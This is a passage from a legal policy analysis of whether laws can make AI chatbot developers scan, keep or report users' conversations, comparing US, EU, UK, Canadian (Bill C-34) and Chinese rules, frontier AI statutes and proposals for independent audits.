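*Warshak* and *Carpenter* concern how the government gets data, so they do not forbid a law that makes companies store it. A record-keeping law would comply with both rulings if it required the government to get a warrant for every conversation it obtained. Defenders of such a law can also cite *Rosenow*, where the court held that official requests to preserve a user's data were not a seizure because he could still use his accounts. But those requests concerned one suspect, and a duty to store everyone's conversations would raise many of the same objections as blanket monitoring.

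Even a law that required developers to keep only flagged conversations would mostly affect innocent people. Banks generally have to keep their records for five years. If the service in the earlier example, which flags about 10,000 conversations a day, kept them that long, it would hold about 18 million conversations, only about 16,000 of them dangerous. A developer would also have to scan every conversation to know which ones to keep, so the law would in effect require searching. Legislators could avoid this by requiring developers to keep only what their voluntary monitoring finds, but then a developer could escape the duty by not monitoring.

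De Mello Barreto suggests safeguards that go beyond those in the banking law. A statute could limit automatic scanning to a fixed list of indicators, forbid developers from handing over unflagged conversations in bulk, and set deletion dates. It could also bar the police from using the records to prosecute lesser offences, and let users sue if someone misused their data. The limit on police use would matter most, because the police would not be tempted to use a search for bioweapons to find drug users.

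### European limits on compulsory searches and storage

European courts have rejected broad storage duties. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies store data on who communicated with whom, when and where. The court counted it in the directive's favour that it did not cover the content of messages, so a duty to store the text of every chat would be harder to defend. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction includes the United Kingdom, found that Russia had violated the right to private life by making messaging services store the content of all messages for up to six months and help the authorities decrypt them.

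A narrower duty could survive in the EU, especially if it covered only conversations a developer had already identified as serious threats. But the EU has so far left even CSAM scanning voluntary, under the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy rules.

UK law goes further. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to find CSAM, including in private messages. Ofcom does not appear to have used this power yet, and ministers told Parliament in 2023 that it could do so only where suitable technology existed. An order would also have to be proportionate. A legislature can therefore authorise compulsory searches in a country without a Fourth Amendment, but no court has yet decided whether a particular order would be compatible with human rights.

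### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, describes it as one of the first Canadian statutes to impose direct safety duties on chatbot operators. It would cover chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, if they have many users or the government considers them a significant risk. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would enforce it.

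House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) limits compulsory searches in two places. Under section 12, operators need not search proactively for "harmful content", which the bill defines as seven categories, including CSAM, incitement to violence and terrorist material. Regulations could nevertheless require technology that stops people from uploading CSAM. Section 11 exempts private messaging on social media and other online services, but it does not mention chatbots. A teenager's message to a chatbot could therefore trigger a legal duty even though the bill would not cover the same words sent privately to a friend.

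That duty is in section 51. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user". It must then direct the user to a suitable, currently available crisis service where they can talk to a human.

The bill would let operators decide whether to call the police. Under section 17, the Commission would have to issue guidelines on when operators should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Under section 58, operators would have to tell the Commission what criteria they use for such notifications, "if any", and how many they made. This information would be public, except for details that could harm an investigation. The bill would provide much of the transparency that Geist asked for after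 the shooting.

### Would chatbots have to monitor everything?

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a Canadian legal advocacy group, objects to the bill's "unspecified" monitoring and crisis-intervention duties. Its vice-president, Luke Neilson, argues in an Epoch Times article that operators would have to "monitor everything", because software cannot find the conversations covered by section 51 without examining many lawful ones. He expects people to avoid subjects such as terrorism, crime and mental health, and companies to report doubtful cases to the police to protect themselves.

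The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* states that services would not have to "proactively monitor or remove all harmful content". This does not answer Neilson, because the assurance rests on section 12, which covers only the seven categories, and a user's statement that they want to die does not normally fall into any of them. A chatbot has to examine every message for signs of a crisis to comply with section 51.

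But a chatbot already processes every message to answer it, and it can reply with a crisis line's number without storing a warning or alerting anyone. Neilson also reads section 51 as requiring companies to refer conversations to crisis services, which might include the police, but the text requires the chatbot to direct the user to the service, and the user can decide whether to contact it.

A better reason for concern is that operators are under pressure to do more than section 51 requires. For harmful content, they need only take measures "adequate to mitigate the risk", but section 51 has no such qualification. Operators would also have to keep all records needed to show that they comply, and penalties could reach 3% of worldwide revenue or 10 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater. A cautious company might store every interrupted conversation as evidence and have staff check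 each one. Neilson cites the penalties but not the defence of due diligence, which would protect a company that had taken reasonable care.

Legislators could remove much of this pressure with a short amendment stating that section 51 does not require companies to store conversations or have staff read them, and that test results and total numbers are enough to show compliance. A developer could then show the Commission how often its chatbot recognised a crisis in a set of invented conversations.

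US states have already imposed similar duties on operators of AI companions, chatbots designed for ongoing personal relationships. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. A comparable California law took effect in January 2026, and from July 2027 operators there must also report how many referrals they make, without any personal information. Because the state receives only totals, a defendant would have little basis for a Fourth Amendment objection to these laws.

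### The Charter statement and the bill's progress

The Canadian government must explain how each of its bills affects Charter rights. The justice minister presented the statement for Bill C-34, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), late, on 19 October, more than four months after the bill. Under the section 8 test it sets out, a law that authorises a search must strike a fair balance between privacy and the state's aim, and may intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary.

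Geist (2026) writes in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* that most of the statement repeats the one for Bill C-63, an earlier proposal that failed, and that the new analysis covers the ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the age checks needed to enforce it. Bill C-63 focused on social media, as the law firm Torys notes in *Bill C-34* (2026). If Geist is right, the government has not seriously addressed the privacy objection to the chatbot duty.

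Section 51 would probably pass the section 8 test if operators followed it in the least intrusive way. An automatic reply that nobody else sees intrudes very little, and it could save a life. Passing conversations to the police is more sensitive in Canada than in the United States. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada held that police conducted a search when they asked an internet provider for a customer's name and address without a warrant, even though the provider gave them the details voluntarily. A company that contacts the police on its own initiative is in a different position, but the more closely it follows official guidelines, the more easily a defendant can argue that it acted for the state.

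The bill is not yet law. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reported that the House of Commons heritage committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. By 5 December only one day of public testimony remained, and the committee will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. The bill then needs a final vote in the House and Senate approval.

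Most of the public argument has been about the under-16 ban, so the chatbot provisions may receive little scrutiny. They would also take time to apply. The government has to set up the Commission and decide how many users a chatbot must have before the Act covers it. An opposition member told the House that, by the government's estimate, the Commission could not issue rules or guidance for 12 to 18 months or more.

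### What frontier AI laws demand

Laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) regulate developers rather than users. The table lists the main duties these laws place on large developers.

| Law or code | Main duties | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. | No compulsory audit |
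| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to the California and New York laws | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model. |
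| EU code of practice, which is voluntary | Write a safety framework and a report on each model, and report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. | Independent evaluation, with exceptions |

The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California shortens its deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

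None of these duties requires a developer to search its users' conversations or give them to a regulator. A developer can write a safety framework without any personal data, and it can test a model on invented prompts. An incident report may have to describe what a user did, but it rarely needs to name the user.

User data matter indirectly, because some incidents are discovered only when someone examines how people use a model. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors little will discover and report less, as with CSAM. The EU code calls for developers to keep monitoring for serious risks after release. It lists privacy-preserving logging, user feedback and rewards for people who report flaws as possible methods. Developers can choose among these methods, but any that involve personal data must comply with the GDPR.

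### What auditors and government testers may see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that published information will never be enough to judge a developer's safety claims, because many important details are legitimately secret. They propose giving independent auditors deep access to non-public information under strict security. The access would include a model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, records of management decisions and interviews with staff.

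Nearly everything on this list belongs to the developer, which can lawfully share it under a confidentiality agreement. But users have rights over their conversations that the developer cannot waive. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover risks such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. Auditors would sometimes need conversations to assess these risks, because they can learn little from a company's written policy on suicidal users about how its chatbot treats them.

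The paper describes four levels of assurance. The first matches current best practice, and the authors recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

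An auditor can check many claims about users with a small sample. For example, if a developer states that its staff handle flagged threats correctly, and the auditor finds no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The auditor could read those cases on the developer's premises, with names removed, and take away only the result. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share, much as Clio does with conversations.

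The legal conditions depend on who the auditor is:

- In the EU, an auditor that decides for itself which personal data to examine and why is responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis. A statute that required the audit and specified the access would supply one.
- In the United States, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act lets the services it covers give account records to a private auditor, but not the contents of messages unless an exception such as consent applies.
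- A US government tester faces stricter rules, because the Act restricts voluntary disclosure of account records to the government as well.

Government testers can do most of their work without users' data. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The testers need access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can compel such access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.

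Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed broader powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants US legislation to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. These powers would raise few privacy problems for users because they concern models and company plans. The exception is a government-paid evaluator who can open flagged conversations at will, since defendants could argue that this is a warrantless search. A statute should keep such evaluators away from identifiable conversations or require a warrant.

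Developers have constitutional rights. In 2015 the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they were punished for refusing it. An inspection law for AI developers should therefore let a company challenge a demand for records before it is penalized, and include a fast procedure for emergencies.

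Canada's bill offers a cautious model for giving researchers access to data. The Commission could approve researchers and order operators to give them data, but the researchers would choose from an inventory that excludes conversations between users and chatbots. They could study how a company handles complaints, for example, but not whether its chatbot gave good advice. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices, which would be a sensible condition for any wider access.

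### China's identity and content duties

China requires much of what Western legislators leave voluntary. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover services that use AI to generate text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify users' real identities, for instance through a mobile phone number or identity card. They also have a duty to search, because they must use software or staff to review what users enter and what the system produces.

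Separate measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activities to warn the user or restrict the account, keep records and report the matter to the authorities. The measures also prohibit providers from collecting unnecessary personal data or unlawfully keeping inputs that identify a user, so Chinese law recognises data minimisation too. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI companions that went further than Canada's section 51. The draft rules would require a person to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide, and to notify the user's guardian or emergency contact.

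China's rules show that companies can run popular AI services while checking every exchange and identifying every user. It is unclear whether this prevents violence, as there are no reliable public figures on how many attacks it has stopped or how many innocent people it has affected. The rules also forbid political content such as incitement to subvert state power, and software used to detect bomb-making can also be used to detect dissent. Users in China cannot ask an independent constitutional court to strike down the rules.

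### Which measures can be compulsory?

The table sorts the measures into those that at least one of the four jurisdictions already requires, those that the law only permits, and those that would need a new law.

| Measure | Position | Main reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents | Can be required | California and the EU already do so. |
| Independent audits of a developer's own records | Can be required | Illinois will require them from 2028. |
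| Referring suicidal users to crisis services | Can be required | New York and California require it for AI companions, and Canada would need to pass Bill C-34. |
| Reporting CSAM that a company has found | Can be required | US law imposes no duty to look for it. |
| Using special category data to test for bias | Only permitted in the EU | Article 4a sets strict conditions and creates no duty to use such data. |
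| Scanning private messages for CSAM | Only permitted in the EU and the US | The EU derogation expires in April 2028, while UK law contains an unused power to order scanning. |
| Searching all conversations with a chatbot for dangerous plans | Only permitted | A US duty could endanger prosecutions, and a European one would probably be disproportionate. |
| Reporting users' threats of violence to the police | Needs new legislation in the US and Canada | EU hosting services already have a duty to report threats to life that they learn of. |
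| Keeping flagged conversations for the police | Needs new legislation | The law would have to be narrow and require a warrant for access. |
| Letting the US government block a risky training run | Needs new legislation | Amodei's proposal is not law. |
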